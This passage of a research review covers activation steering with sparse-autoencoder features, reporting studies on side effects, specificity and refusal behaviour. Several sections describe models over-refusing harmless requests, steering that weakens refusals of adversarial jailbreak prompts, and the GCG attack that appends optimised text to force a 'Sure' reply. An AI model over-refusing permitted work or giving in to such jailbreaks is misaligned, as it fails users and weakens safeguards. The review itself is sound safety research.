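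The dictionary also depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of the two SAEs in each pair to make the matched vectors as similar as possible, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

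By this standard, two SAEs trained on the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given SAE still appeared in none of the others. Many of these features had clear meanings, so we can't dismiss them all as noise.

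The overlap was greater for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active features and set the rest to zero. Earlier studies reported more than 90% overlap for smaller L1-trained SAEs on GPT-2, so low overlap isn't inevitable. Overlap also rose with longer training and fell as the dictionary grew. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but doesn't provide a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

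The number of features that a push disturbs depends on the SAE used to count them. A direction that is one feature in one SAE may have no close match in another, which would presumably need several features to represent it. The same push would then be narrow when measured with the first SAE and broad when measured with the second.

### Predicting side effects before steering

If overlapping directions cause side effects, it should be possible to estimate those effects from the SAE before steering. Duan tested this on GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using an existing SAE for each model and 300 features per SAE.

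Duan steered each feature by adding its decoder direction, at a strength of 1.0, to the last token of 48-token passages from Wikipedia. The passages included some where the feature was highly active, some chosen at random, and some where it was barely active or inactive. Duan then measured two things:

- **Effect stability** is how consistently steering changes the logits. Duan averaged the changes over all passages, took the cosine between each passage's change and that average, and averaged the cosines. A score of 1 means that steering moves the model's predictions in the same direction every time.
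- **Collateral spread** is how many other features steering disturbs. Duan used a second SAE at a later layer and counted how many features in a fixed set changed by more than 0.05. The main score divides this count by the size of the change in the logits, so a feature doesn't look clean merely because pushing it does very little.

Duan then computed a set of predictors without steering the model. Some described geometry, such as the lengths of the feature's vectors and how crowded its decoder direction is, measured by its average cosine similarity with its nearest neighbours. Others described which features tend to be active together, or the feature's direct-logit footprint, which is the effect its decoder direction would have on the logits if it skipped the remaining layers. Duan fitted a regression to these predictors and tested it on features not used in the fit.

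The regression ranked the features better than a baseline that used only how strongly each feature normally activates. The table gives the gain in rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted and measured orders match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. Each gain is an average over eight measures of stability, collateral effects and effect size.

| Model | Type of SAE | Gain over activation-strength baseline | Best single predictor of a side effect | What screening improved |
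|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | ReLU | 0.249 | Crowding of the decoder direction | Stability and collateral |
| Pythia 70M | ReLU | 0.299 | Direct-logit footprint | Stability |
| Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU | 0.182 | Length of the encoder vector | Collateral, slightly |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TopK | 0.386 | Direct-logit footprint | Collateral |

The predictions were useful but far from exact. The rank correlation between the number of other features each feature was predicted to disturb and the number it did disturb was 0.63 in Llama and 0.38 in Gemma. For the version of stability that ignores the sign of the effect, the correlation in Gemma was 0.03, no better than guessing.

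The best predictor also differed between models. In GPT-2, features with more crowded decoder directions disturbed more of the later features, with a correlation of 0.47, as the geometric account would suggest. In Pythia, crowding predicted lower stability, but geometry alone was a very weak predictor of collateral effects. Anyone applying this method to a new model would first have to steer a sample of its features to learn which predictors work there.

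The last column of the table shows a more practical test. Duan used the regression to pick 25 to 32 features that should steer cleanly and an equal number that should steer messily, then steered both groups on new passages. In Llama, the clean group disturbed 0.209 features per unit of effect and the messy group 0.281. Both groups changed the logits by almost the same amount, so a weaker push doesn't explain the difference. In GPT-2, the clean group had a stability of 0.610, against 0.538 for the messy group, and a collateral score of 3.49 against 4.01, though the difference in collateral was not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. In Pythia, only stability was clearly better in the clean group. In Gemma, the clean group's collateral score was 0.433 against 0.450, a statistically significant but tiny difference.

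The result for Llama also depended on which SAEs were used. When Duan replaced the 32,000-feature SAEs with 128,000-feature ones, the gain over the baseline fell from 0.386 to 0.266. The clean group still had a lower collateral score, 0.248 against 0.293, but the difference was no longer significant.

The stability scores are low in the two larger models. Even the features picked as clean scored only 0.22 in Llama and 0.17 in Gemma, compared with 0.61 in GPT-2 and 0.88 in Pythia. This agrees with Hoang and colleagues' results from removing features in Gemma 2 2B. In both experiments, changing one feature moved the predictions in very different directions from one text to the next.

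The biggest limitation is that the pushes were weak. Duan steered a Llama model at a strength of 1.0, while Louapre, steering Llama 3.1 8B one layer earlier, saw almost no effect at strengths below 5. The two strengths aren't exactly comparable, because the decoder vectors in Duan's Llama SAE vary in length. In the screening tests on the three smaller models, the KL divergence between the predictions with and without steering (zero if they are identical) averaged 0.007 or less, so the pushes barely changed what the models predicted. The first-order formula should also work best for pushes this small.

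Duan tried other strengths only in GPT-2. The clean group stayed more stable at 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, but at 2.0 it no longer had significantly less collateral. Between 0.5 and 1.0, the clean group's collateral per unit of effect more than doubled, from 0.76 to 1.71, so the number of disturbed features grew faster than the effect. One would expect this if more features were crossing a threshold as the strength increased. If this continues at the strengths people use in practice, features that look clean in a weak test may not stay clean.

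Steering only the last token is another limitation, since most experiments steer every token and let the changes build up over a whole reply. The collateral score is only a proxy for harm. Pushing a bridge feature at one layer should activate bridge features at the next, but the score counts these activations as collateral. It also doesn't measure whether the model got worse at anything, such as solving math problems.

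### Crowded directions need a smaller push

Duan's results for GPT-2 suggest avoiding features with crowded decoder directions, but Khan and colleagues found a reason to prefer them, because these features generally needed a smaller push than isolated ones. For each feature, Khan and colleagues tried strengths from 0.25 to 20 on 100 prompts and recorded the smallest strength that produced a fixed behavioural change.

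The rank correlation between crowding and the required strength was strongest at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at −0.55. It was −0.29 and −0.51 at two layers of Gemma 2 2B, and about −0.2 at two layers of Llama 3.1 8B. At the deepest layer tested in the 2B model, it was too weak to distinguish from chance. Crowding predicted only the order of the features by required strength, and explained almost none of the variation in the actual strengths. Someone could therefore use it to choose which features to try first, but not to decide how hard to push them.

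Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was an exception. Among the features that reached the threshold, crowding was unrelated to the strength they needed. Features that never reached it tended to be more crowded, the reverse of the usual pattern. Khan and colleagues suspect that this is due to how the model's SAE was trained.

They explain their main result by the same interference that causes side effects. Pushing along a crowded direction also moves the activation along neighbouring directions, which helps if those neighbours promote the same behaviour. To check this, they averaged the decoder directions of all the features they had selected for the behaviour and measured how well each feature's neighbours lined up with that average. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered features lined up about 3.4 times as well as those of hard-to-steer features. A disturbed neighbour can therefore be a help or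 a side effect, depending on what it represents and what the person steering wants.

Khan and colleagues agree with Duan that an SAE's weights carry information about how a feature will steer, that overlap with other features is a likely reason, and that the pattern changes from model to model. On Gemma 2 2B, Khan and colleagues found a clear pattern, while Duan's predictions were at their weakest. These findings don't contradict each other, because the results come from steering at different layers and measuring different outcomes.

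It's unclear whether steering crowded or isolated features does less damage overall. Each unit of push along a crowded direction affects its neighbours more, but crowded features need a smaller push. Suppose an isolated feature needs a push of 10 and has a cosine of 0.1 with its neighbours, while a crowded feature needs a push of 3 and has a cosine of 0.4 with its neighbours. Steering the isolated feature moves the activation by 1 along each neighbour, and steering the crowded one moves it by 1.2. If the crowded feature needed a push of only 2, it would move the activation by 0.8 and disturb each neighbour less than the isolated feature does. Khan and colleagues didn't measure side effects, but they propose doing so with each feature at the smallest strength that works for it. That would be a fairer test than Duan's, which used a single strength for all features.

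## How can one tell whether only the intended behaviour changed?

Duan's collateral score counts disturbed features, not damage that a user would notice. Finding that damage requires comparing the steered and unsteered models on behaviour that should have stayed the same. No test covers everything a language model does, so the answer depends heavily on what the tester thinks to check.

In 2024, *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* criticised researchers for relying mostly on subjective demonstrations. It called for evaluations that use test prompts resembling the model's real tasks, consider the probabilities behind its answers, allow comparison between different target behaviours, and include baselines.

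### What to measure

Suppose the goal is to reduce over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. A safety-trained model might, for example, refuse to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. A test of steering against this needs at least four measurements:

| What to measure | Question in this case | Common test |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | Does the model answer more harmless requests that sound dangerous? | Share of such requests it answers |
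| Fluency | Does it still write readable text? | Perplexity, or a grade from another language model |
| Unrelated abilities | Can it still recall facts and do math? | MMLU, GSM8K |
| Nearby behaviours | Does it still refuse harmful requests? | Share of harmful requests it refuses |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, on average, according to a language model, and lower values usually mean more fluent text. But steering too strongly can make text repetitive, and repetitive text can have low perplexity because it is easy to predict. It therefore helps to count repeated phrases as well, as Louapre did.

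The last row is the easiest to forget and probably the most important. Decoder directions tend to overlap most with those of related concepts, so steering along one is more likely to change a related behaviour than, for example, the model's knowledge of geography. Running only MMLU and GSM8K therefore checks for damage where it is least likely.

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call the absence of side effects specificity and divide it into three kinds. General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it preserves related behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests. Robust specificity means that it still preserves those related behaviours when the inputs differ from the ones used to build the steering vector. For each kind, they calculate

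Δ = m(M′) − m(M)

where M is the unsteered model, M′ is the steered model and m is a score for which higher is better. A large negative Δ is a side effect.

They also reviewed the tests of 12 earlier methods and benchmarks. Eight had some test of general specificity, two had at least a partial test of control specificity, and none had a test of robust specificity.

### A case study of over-refusal

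Goyal and Daumé then steered four instruction-tuned models against over-refusal, using five methods that each compute a direction from labelled examples:

- The difference of averages is the ordinary dense steering vector.
- A linear probe uses the weights of a classifier that separates the two sets of examples.
- A supervised steering vector is a vector trained to make the desired answers more likely.
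- ReFT-r1 combines the aims of the previous two.
- Partial orthogonalization takes a direction for over-refusal, removes the part that overlaps with a direction for justified refusal, and deletes what is left from the activations.

They left out SAEs, citing evidence that SAEs steer less well, so their results are about dense vectors. The same tests would also work for an SAE decoder direction.

To guard against side effects, they included harmful requests paired with refusals in the examples used to build the directions, so that the model would keep refusing such requests. They also chose each steering strength to maximize the gap between the model's compliance with harmless requests and its compliance with harmful ones.

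The table gives each model's unsteered score, on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by the smallest and largest change among the five methods. The safety scores come from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content. Adversarial prompts are harmful requests with added text designed to get around a model's refusals.

| Model | Answers harmless requests | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety on adversarial prompts |
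|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 (+0.04 to +0.10) | 0.97 (−0.10 to +0.01) | 0.55 (−0.30 to −0.19) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.84 (+0.04 to +0.10) | 0.88 (−0.03 to +0.05) | 0.60 (−0.18 to −0.05) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 (+0.16 to +0.32) | 0.95 (−0.08 to +0.01) | 0.92 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.63 (+0.09 to +0.18) | 0.92 (+0.04) | 0.60 (−0.16 to −0.10) |

Steering worked and mostly preserved general specificity. The one clear exception was the supervised steering vector in Qwen, which cut MMLU accuracy from 0.62 to 0.33. Steering also mostly preserved control specificity, although the linear probe lowered the larger Llama model's safety on plain harmful requests by 10 points.

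Steering failed on robust specificity, as safety on adversarial prompts fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. Goyal and Daumé report a fall of 35% to 55% for the larger Llama model, but these percentages are relative to a starting score of only 0.55. Most of these steered models would have passed a test that covered only fluency, general abilities and plain harmful requests.

Goyal and Daumé suggest that adversarial wording moves the activations for a harmful request closer to those for harmless requests, into the region where steering increases compliance. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of the activations at one layer of Qwen, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

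They found a similar pattern when they steered models to trust a supplied text over their own memory. The models could still answer from memory when given no text, but irrelevant or misleading text distracted them more than before steering.

Even a harmless change in the inputs, such as a switch of language, can expose side effects. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, gave steered models prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as well as English. On Gemma 2 2B, most of the 13 methods they report brought out the target concept about as well in the other languages as in English. But 11 of the 13 reduced the relevance of the answers more than they did in English, and nine reduced fluency more.

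### Random directions as a control

Comparing a steered model with an unsteered one shows the total change, but not whether it depends on the chosen direction. Goyal and Daumé used the unsteered model as their baseline, so their results don't rule out that adding a random vector of the same size would also have weakened the refusals.

Steering with a random direction of the same length helps identify the cause of damage to other behaviour. If the random direction does as much damage as the real one, the damage probably comes from the strength of the steering. If it does much less, the damage has more to do with what the real direction represents.

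*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports tests of a difference-of-averages vector in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. As the steering strength rose from 10 to 40, the KL divergence from the unsteered model's predictions rose from 0.019 to 0.303. Matched random directions produced between 54% and 60% as much divergence at every strength tested. A large part of the disturbance therefore seems to come from the size of the push, whatever its direction.

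Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used three kinds of control for difference-of-averages vectors in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

- random directions with the same length as the real vector
- vectors computed from the same pairs of examples, but with the "desired" and "opposite" labels swapped at random
- random directions with their strength adjusted until they disturbed predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did

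The real vectors raised the probability of the target answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while all three controls barely changed it. The last control is the strictest because it rules out the possibility that merely disturbing the model made the target answer more likely.

However, random directions aren't always this harmless. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the target measure by 7.8 points at the highest strength. Compared with that random direction, steering upwards added 33.9 points and steering downwards removed 24.9. Compared with no steering, the changes were about +26 and −33 points. Whether upward or downward steering looks more effective therefore depends on the baseline.

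In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), by contrast, a random direction barely moved the judged scores, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. Both papers tested only one random direction, and another might have given a different result. Raj sampled 20 for each comparison.

### When one score hides what changed

A summary score can improve for the wrong reason. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered language models to reduce social bias. In pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, steering suppressed stereotyped outputs as intended. In fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, but the aggregate metrics did not show this.

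An invented example shows how this can happen. It borrows the format of StereoSet, a test of bias that *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) describes. Each item offers a stereotyped completion, one that goes against the stereotype, and an unrelated one, such as "soft", "determined" and "fish". Suppose the bias score is the share of stereotyped answers among the two related kinds:

| | Stereotyped | Against the stereotype | Unrelated | Bias score |
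|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50% | 30% | 20% | 62.5% |
| Steering reduces stereotypes | 42% | 38% | 20% | 52.5% |
| Steering reduces unrelated answers | 50% | 45% | 5% | 52.6% |

The bias score improves by about 10 points in both steered cases, but in the last row the model gives the stereotyped answer exactly as often as before. It gives fewer nonsensical answers, which may be welcome but wasn't the purpose of the steering. Someone who saw only the bias score would think the stereotypes had declined. Reporting the three kinds of answer separately avoids this mistake.

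Raedler and colleagues use *fidelity* to mean how well an intervention affects a model as intended. They suspect that fine-tuning makes a model's activations point in more similar directions, so steering meant for one behaviour also affects others. This is a hypothesis, but their results are a good reason to test steering on the version of the model that people will use.

*Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) found another way for a bias score to mislead. Steering against bias could make "unknown" the model's most likely answer even on questions where the text makes clear which social group is correct. The model then avoids stereotypes but gets these questions wrong.

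### Comparing methods at equal effect

Suppose method A changes the target behaviour in 60% of cases and lowers MMLU accuracy by 2 points, while method B changes it in 90% of cases and lowers accuracy by 8 points. A does less damage but also changes the target behaviour less often, so these numbers don't show that either method is cleaner.

A seems to do less damage than B relative to its effect, losing about 0.03 points of accuracy for each percentage point of effect, compared with 0.09 for B. This comparison assumes that damage grows in proportion to the effect, which may well be false because features in later layers have thresholds.

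A better test is to reduce B's strength until it also changes 60% of cases. If the side effect is then a 1-point loss, B is cleaner at that level, and if the loss is 4 points, A is cleaner. The order could reverse at 90%, or A's output might break down before it reaches 90%. So the comparison requires running both methods at a range of strengths and plotting their side effects against their effect on the target.

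Goyal and Daumé chose one strength for each method, which makes the methods hard to compare. They describe partial orthogonalization as more balanced, with moderate gains and smaller losses of robustness. In Gemma, it increased answers to harmless requests by 9 points and reduced safety on adversarial prompts by 10. The difference of averages increased answers by 18 points and reduced safety by 16, which is a smaller loss for each point gained. But on a second, harder set of harmless requests, the two methods gained almost the same amount, 20 and 19 points, so partial orthogonalization lost less safety for each point gained. Even if one compares methods at equal gains, the result therefore depends on how one measures the gain.

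Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including two that use SAE decoder directions, on two sizes of Gemma 2. They ran each adjustable method at several strengths and plotted the average of 11 side-effect measures (AxBench uses only two) against how clearly the target concept appeared. Side effects generally grew with the effect on the target concept.

An average of 11 measures can hide changes, because a loss on one measure can cancel a gain on another. Yang and colleagues found that the ranking of the methods varied from measure to measure. Some weak pushes also improved abilities they weren't aimed at. Reversing the direction removed these gains or turned them into losses, which suggests that they came from what the direction represents rather than from just any small disturbance.

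Raj instead set a limit on acceptable damage and looked for the largest effect within it. Raj tested seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal, steering both towards and away from each in the four models, for a total of 56 cases. In each case, Raj looked for the most effective strength that kept losses on MMLU and two other tests within the limit, then tried that strength on new questions without further tuning.

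With side effects limited to 1 percentage point, Raj found a usable strength in 24 of the 56 cases. On new questions, 23 of those still changed the target behaviour, but only 9 did so within the limit. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 passed both checks. A setting that stays within the limit on the questions used to choose it may therefore exceed it on others.

Some of these failures could be noise. Raj required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to stay within the budget, and with at most 1,500 questions per test, a loss of 1 point is hard to rule out. Real losses can also go undetected. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, MMLU accuracy fell from 42.3% to 40.0% on 1,000 questions, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. A test of that size could easily miss Method A's loss of 2 points.

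### Long answers and language-model judges

All three tests in Raj's budget are multiple-choice and compare the probabilities of a few given answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything. When Raj ran the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on GSM8K, where the model has to write out its reasoning, accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points. This figure is rough, because each setting was tested on only 64 questions and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases.

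One possible reason is that small disturbances accumulate in a long answer. If steering gave every token a 1% chance of ruining the answer, a one-token answer would be fine 99% of the time, but a 200-token answer only about 13% of the time.

Long answers can also show that steering didn't change the target behaviour as expected. Raj gave the models open questions and had another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, grade the answers from 0 to 4. Steering worked in both directions for flattery, where the average grade fell from 2.29 to 1.35 when steered down and rose to 2.77 when steered up. But steering towards refusal slightly reduced it, from 2.62 to 2.51, and steering hallucination in either direction raised it from 1.86 to about 2.08.

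In 12 of the 288 sets of answers, at least one answer reached the 4,096-token limit before finishing. Raj reports this count but removed the sets before grading, so the average grades don't include the worst breakdowns.

Most researchers now use a language model to judge long answers, because reading thousands of them is slow. This judge can grade fluency and relevance, which multiple-choice tests don't measure, but it makes mistakes. Raj kept the judge blind to which answers came from a steered model but didn't check its grades against human ones.

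A judge can also report side effects that don't exist. If the instructions for grading flattery and politeness describe similar things, a model that becomes more flattering will also seem to become more polite. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* found that similar wording in the instructions explained only a few percent of the measured side effects.

Averaging a judge's grades can also mislead. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) found that grades for the target behaviour clustered at 1 and 5, the ends of the scale. An average of 3 could therefore mean that steering worked completely on half the prompts and failed on the rest.

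These methods can only find side effects that someone thought to look for. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this limit in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They gave the original and the altered model the same prompts and asked a language model to describe how the answers differed. A second language model then rated how well new answers fit each description, without knowing which model wrote them. The researchers kept a description only if these ratings distinguished the original model from the altered one, after a statistical correction for the number of descriptions tried.

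To test the procedure, Pope and colleagues secretly instructed one copy of a model to adopt a persona, and repeated this for 36 personas. Even with prompts about other topics, the procedure identified the persona at least once in every run. They then applied it to models altered by knowledge editing, unlearning and training on another model's reasoning, and found both intended and unexpected changes. They didn't apply it to activation steering, where the changes may be subtler than those produced by instructing a model to adopt a persona.

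## What happens to other abilities when a single feature is steered?

Mild steering along one feature can change a model's behaviour while leaving its scores on general tests almost unchanged. With stronger steering, researchers have found large losses in abilities that have no obvious connection to the feature, such as high-school history and grade-school math. Steering therefore looks much more selective when the experimenter wants only a small change in the target behaviour.

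### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported the first broad test of single-feature steering. Esin Durmus and colleagues took 29 features related to social bias and politics from Anthropic's 34-million-feature SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet. They steered with each feature at nine strengths, from −20 to 20, and ran the same four tests each time.

Two of the tests measured bias. BBQ uses multiple-choice questions to measure nine kinds of social bias, including age, religion and disability bias. A second set of questions tested the model's position on abortion and immigration, bringing the total to 11 kinds of bias. The other two tests, MMLU and PubMedQA, measured general ability, with PubMedQA using questions about biomedical research.

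Steering at strengths between −5 and 5, which Anthropic calls the "sweet spot", had little effect on MMLU accuracy with any of the 29 features. Outside that range, accuracy fell steeply. The results on PubMedQA were similar. If these strengths are multiples of a feature's maximum activation, as in "Scaling Monosemanticity", then the best-known demonstration of the Golden Gate Bridge feature was outside the range, since it used ten times the maximum.

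The researchers were surprised that the same range of steering strengths suited all the features. This may be because the damage outside that range depends more on how strongly the model is steered than on what each feature represents. Steering with random vectors of the same length would test this, but the study didn't include that control.

Within the sweet spot, steering often changed the answers it was supposed to change. Moving a feature for opposition to abortion from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. The same change to a feature for left-wing politics reduced that share by 47 points.

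Two features tended to reduce bias in all nine BBQ categories. At a strength of 5, the one labeled "multiple perspectives and balance" reduced the age bias score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, though the overall bias score fell by only about 3%. Accuracy on BBQ stayed about the same. The other feature, for neutrality and impartiality, slightly reduced accuracy, possibly because the model answered "unknown" too often, as *Beyond Bias Scores* found with other steering against bias.

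Other features changed things they had no obvious connection with. Moving a "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by even more, 13%. These increases are odd, since one might expect awareness of bias to reduce it. Durmus and colleagues caution that a feature's label doesn't show which way steering will move the answers.

The political features had stranger effects. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by about 22 points and a political neutrality feature increased them by 24, while the immigration feature increased them by only 4.

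Some of this spillover may come from associations the model has learned, and not from any fault in the SAE. Durmus (2024), in *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, reports what happened when prompts told the unsteered model which views to hold. This table compares two pairs of opposed prompts about abortion with the feature:

| What changed | Shift in anti-abortion answers | Shift in anti-immigration answers |
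|---|---|---|
| Prompt: from generally for abortion rights to generally against abortion | +70 points | +35 points |
| Prompt: from strongly for abortion rights to strongly against abortion | +55 points | +8 points |
| Anti-abortion feature: from −5 to 5 | +50 points | +22 points |

Steering the feature causes more spillover than one pair of prompts and less than the other. A prompt doesn't push along a decoder direction, so at least part of the link between the two topics seems to come from the model itself. The model could plausibly have learned this link from its training text, where people who oppose abortion probably also tend to want less immigration. But a few prompts on two topics can't show how much of the feature's spillover comes from this link.

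MMLU accuracy can also hold steady while the model's writing changes. Durmus reports Claude's completions of the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, Claude offered six endings, one of which used "he". With the gender bias feature at 5, the edge of the sweet spot, it gave a single ending with "she" and added a comment about nursing as a historically female profession. At 12, it started talking about elementary school teachers.

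The study therefore supports the limited claim that 29 features could change some answers without much loss on two tests of knowledge. All four tests were multiple-choice, and the researchers estimated the scores from ten sampled replies per question, which adds noise. They didn't test whether the model could still reason through a problem in writing.

### Steering the output language

Changing the language a model writes in is a good test of whether steering is selective, because the content should stay the same. Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried this with Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*.

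The researchers ran each model on 1,000 sentences in six languages and looked for features that were more active in one language than in the other five. They then added a feature's decoder direction at a strength equal to the average difference in its activation between that language and the others. This is gentle compared with steering at several times a feature's maximum activation. Steering worked best in the later layers, which are closer to the model's output.

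In the main experiment, the models had to translate an English sentence "into a target language" that the prompt didn't name, so only the steering indicated which language to use. Across the three models and five languages, they wrote in the intended language 92% of the time, compared with about 97% when the prompt named the language and about 25% with an older method that changes a set of individual neurons. The 92% is probably slightly too high, because Zwirner and colleagues tried several features on the task and reported the best one for each language.

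The quality of the output fell much further. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference, averaged about 12 with steering and 32 with prompting. Zwirner and colleagues looked at individual outputs and found that most of the translations were correct, but the steered models kept writing after finishing them. After one French sentence about the early detection of cancer, Llama produced a long string of 2s and full stops. Extra text lowers BLEU because the score depends on how much of the output matches the reference. If a perfect 30-word translation is followed by 70 extra words, at most 30% of the words can match.

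This probably explains much of the gap, but perhaps not all. One of the published German translations begins "Auf Montag" instead of "Am Montag" and keeps the English word order. One of the Chinese translations is garbled.

Increasing the steering strength by 50% further improved language accuracy and slightly raised BLEU, while halving the original strength sharply lowered both. Weaker steering therefore did not produce better translations at the strengths tested.

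Steering did better in a second experiment, in which Llama read a passage and a question in English and had to answer in another language. GPT-4 judged whether the answers were correct.

| Language | Method | Answers in that language | Correct, among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Steering | 38% | 71% |
| | Prompting | 36% | 75% |
| | Both | 84% | 71% |
| Spanish | Steering | 80% | 55% |
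| | Prompting | 29% | 62% |
| | Both | 95% | 67% |
| Chinese | Steering | 82% | 58% |
| | Prompting | 20% | 65% |
| | Both | 96% | 57% |

In each language, answers were correct slightly less often with steering than with prompting. Zwirner and colleagues consider the quality similar, and the differences could easily be due to chance. Each language had only 100 questions, so the figure for prompting in Chinese is based on about 20 answers.

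### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien and colleagues found far more damage when they steered Phi-3 Mini to refuse harmful requests more often. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the activations after the sixth of the model's 32 layers. They then listed the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of the unsteered model's refusal to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail.

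They clamped each of these features to 12 in turn and tested the model on a sample of 250 prompts from WildGuard, which contains safe and harmful requests, some disguised as role-play or hypothetical scenarios. Feature 22373 had the largest effect, raising refusals of harmful prompts in the sample from 58% to 97%.

This search also works as a rough control. The SAE's decoder directions all have the same length, so the 52 pushes were about equally strong. Yet 39 of the features changed the refusal rate for harmful prompts by less than 10 points. A push of this size isn't enough by itself to make the model refuse, so the effect of feature 22373 must have something to do with what it represents.

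The table shows the full tests. Feature 20528 had the second-largest effect in the search. XSTest contains safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

| Intervention | Refuses harmful prompts (WildGuard) | Refuses safe prompts (WildGuard) | Refuses safe prompts (XSTest) | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.33% | 6.03% | 21.60% | 68.80% | 65.00% | 82.50% |
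| Feature 22373 at 10 | 90.65% | 40.63% | 36.40% | 58.62% | 60.11% | 69.98% |
| Feature 22373 at 12 | 96.02% | 68.36% | 45.60% | 35.98% | 53.82% | 35.56% |
| Feature 20528 at 12 | 79.10% | 19.47% | 34.40% | 57.51% | 55.21% | 76.88% |
| Both features at 12 | 98.81% | 90.26% | 69.60% | 25.97% | 53.18% | 8.34% |
| System prompt | 69.50% | 18.10% | 55.20% | 68.00% | 67.20% | 83.50% |
| System prompt and attention steering | 91.60% | 56.40% | 71.50% | 56.30% | 63.80% | 69.10% |

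Clamping feature 22373 to 10 raised refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts by 32 points and refusals of safe ones by 35, so the model refused more in general without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 added only 5 points for harmful prompts but 28 for safe ones.

The steered model scored lower on MMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K because it gave wrong answers, not because it refused to answer. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in these tests. In one GSM8K problem, a building has 15 floors with 8 units each, and three quarters of the units are occupied. The steered model answered that 270 units are empty, but the correct answer is 30.

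On MMLU, the steered model chose answer C far more often than any other, although the correct answers are spread about evenly over the four letters. At a clamp of 12, the model had lost three quarters of its lead over guessing, which would score about 25%.

Accuracy fell in all 57 MMLU subjects. It dropped from 81% to 27% in high school world history, and from 89% to 41% in marketing, which has little to do with danger. It fell only 5 points in college mathematics, but the model had scored only 35% there before steering. Most of the other subjects with small losses also had low scores before steering.

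Steering, rather than the SAE itself, caused the losses in accuracy. When O'Brien and colleagues passed the activations through the SAE without steering, MMLU accuracy fell by about 2 points and GSM8K accuracy rose by 3.

To find out whether refusal was a special case, O'Brien and colleagues also steered with one of the 52 features that seemed to represent Western philosophy. This lowered accuracy at least as much as steering with the refusal feature did. The model credited the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles to "the artist and philosopher Alan Turing" and brought up Kant when asked how to cancel a mobile subscription, but it still correctly said where the United Nations has its headquarters.

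In the search, steering this feature also reduced refusals of harmful prompts from 58% to 34%. When asked how to sabotage a neighbour's brakes, the model discussed sabotage as a philosophical idea, without refusing or helping.

The damage is therefore not specific to making models safer. The paper has no random-direction control, and the philosophy feature is only a partial substitute for one. But steering either of two unrelated features did serious harm, so the cause may be the steering strength or the choice of layer.

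Feature 22373 may also play some part in ordinary questions. O'Brien and colleagues tried multiplying the value the encoder gave it instead of clamping it. A factor of 100 barely changed MMLU accuracy, but a factor of 500 reduced it to 1.8%, so far below chance that the model must have mostly stopped giving valid answers. For this to happen, the feature must have been at least slightly active on these questions, though multiplying by 500 would magnify even a meaningless activation.

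Clamping both refusal features to 12 reduced the MMLU score to the level of guessing and the GSM8K score to 8%. This doesn't show that steering two features is worse than steering one at equal strength, because the combined push may also have been stronger. If the two directions are at right angles, two pushes of 12 combine into one of about 17.

O'Brien and colleagues got their best trade-off by steering the same pair of features weakly. They tested this against GCG, an attack that adds optimised text to a harmful request to make the model start its reply with "Sure". With both features at 4, a combined strength of about 5.7, the attack's success rate fell from 54% to 13%. MMLU accuracy fell by 3 points and GSM8K accuracy rose by 2.

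However, they optimised the attack against the unsteered model, so an attacker who could optimise against the steered model might do better. They also don't report how often the model refused safe requests at this setting.

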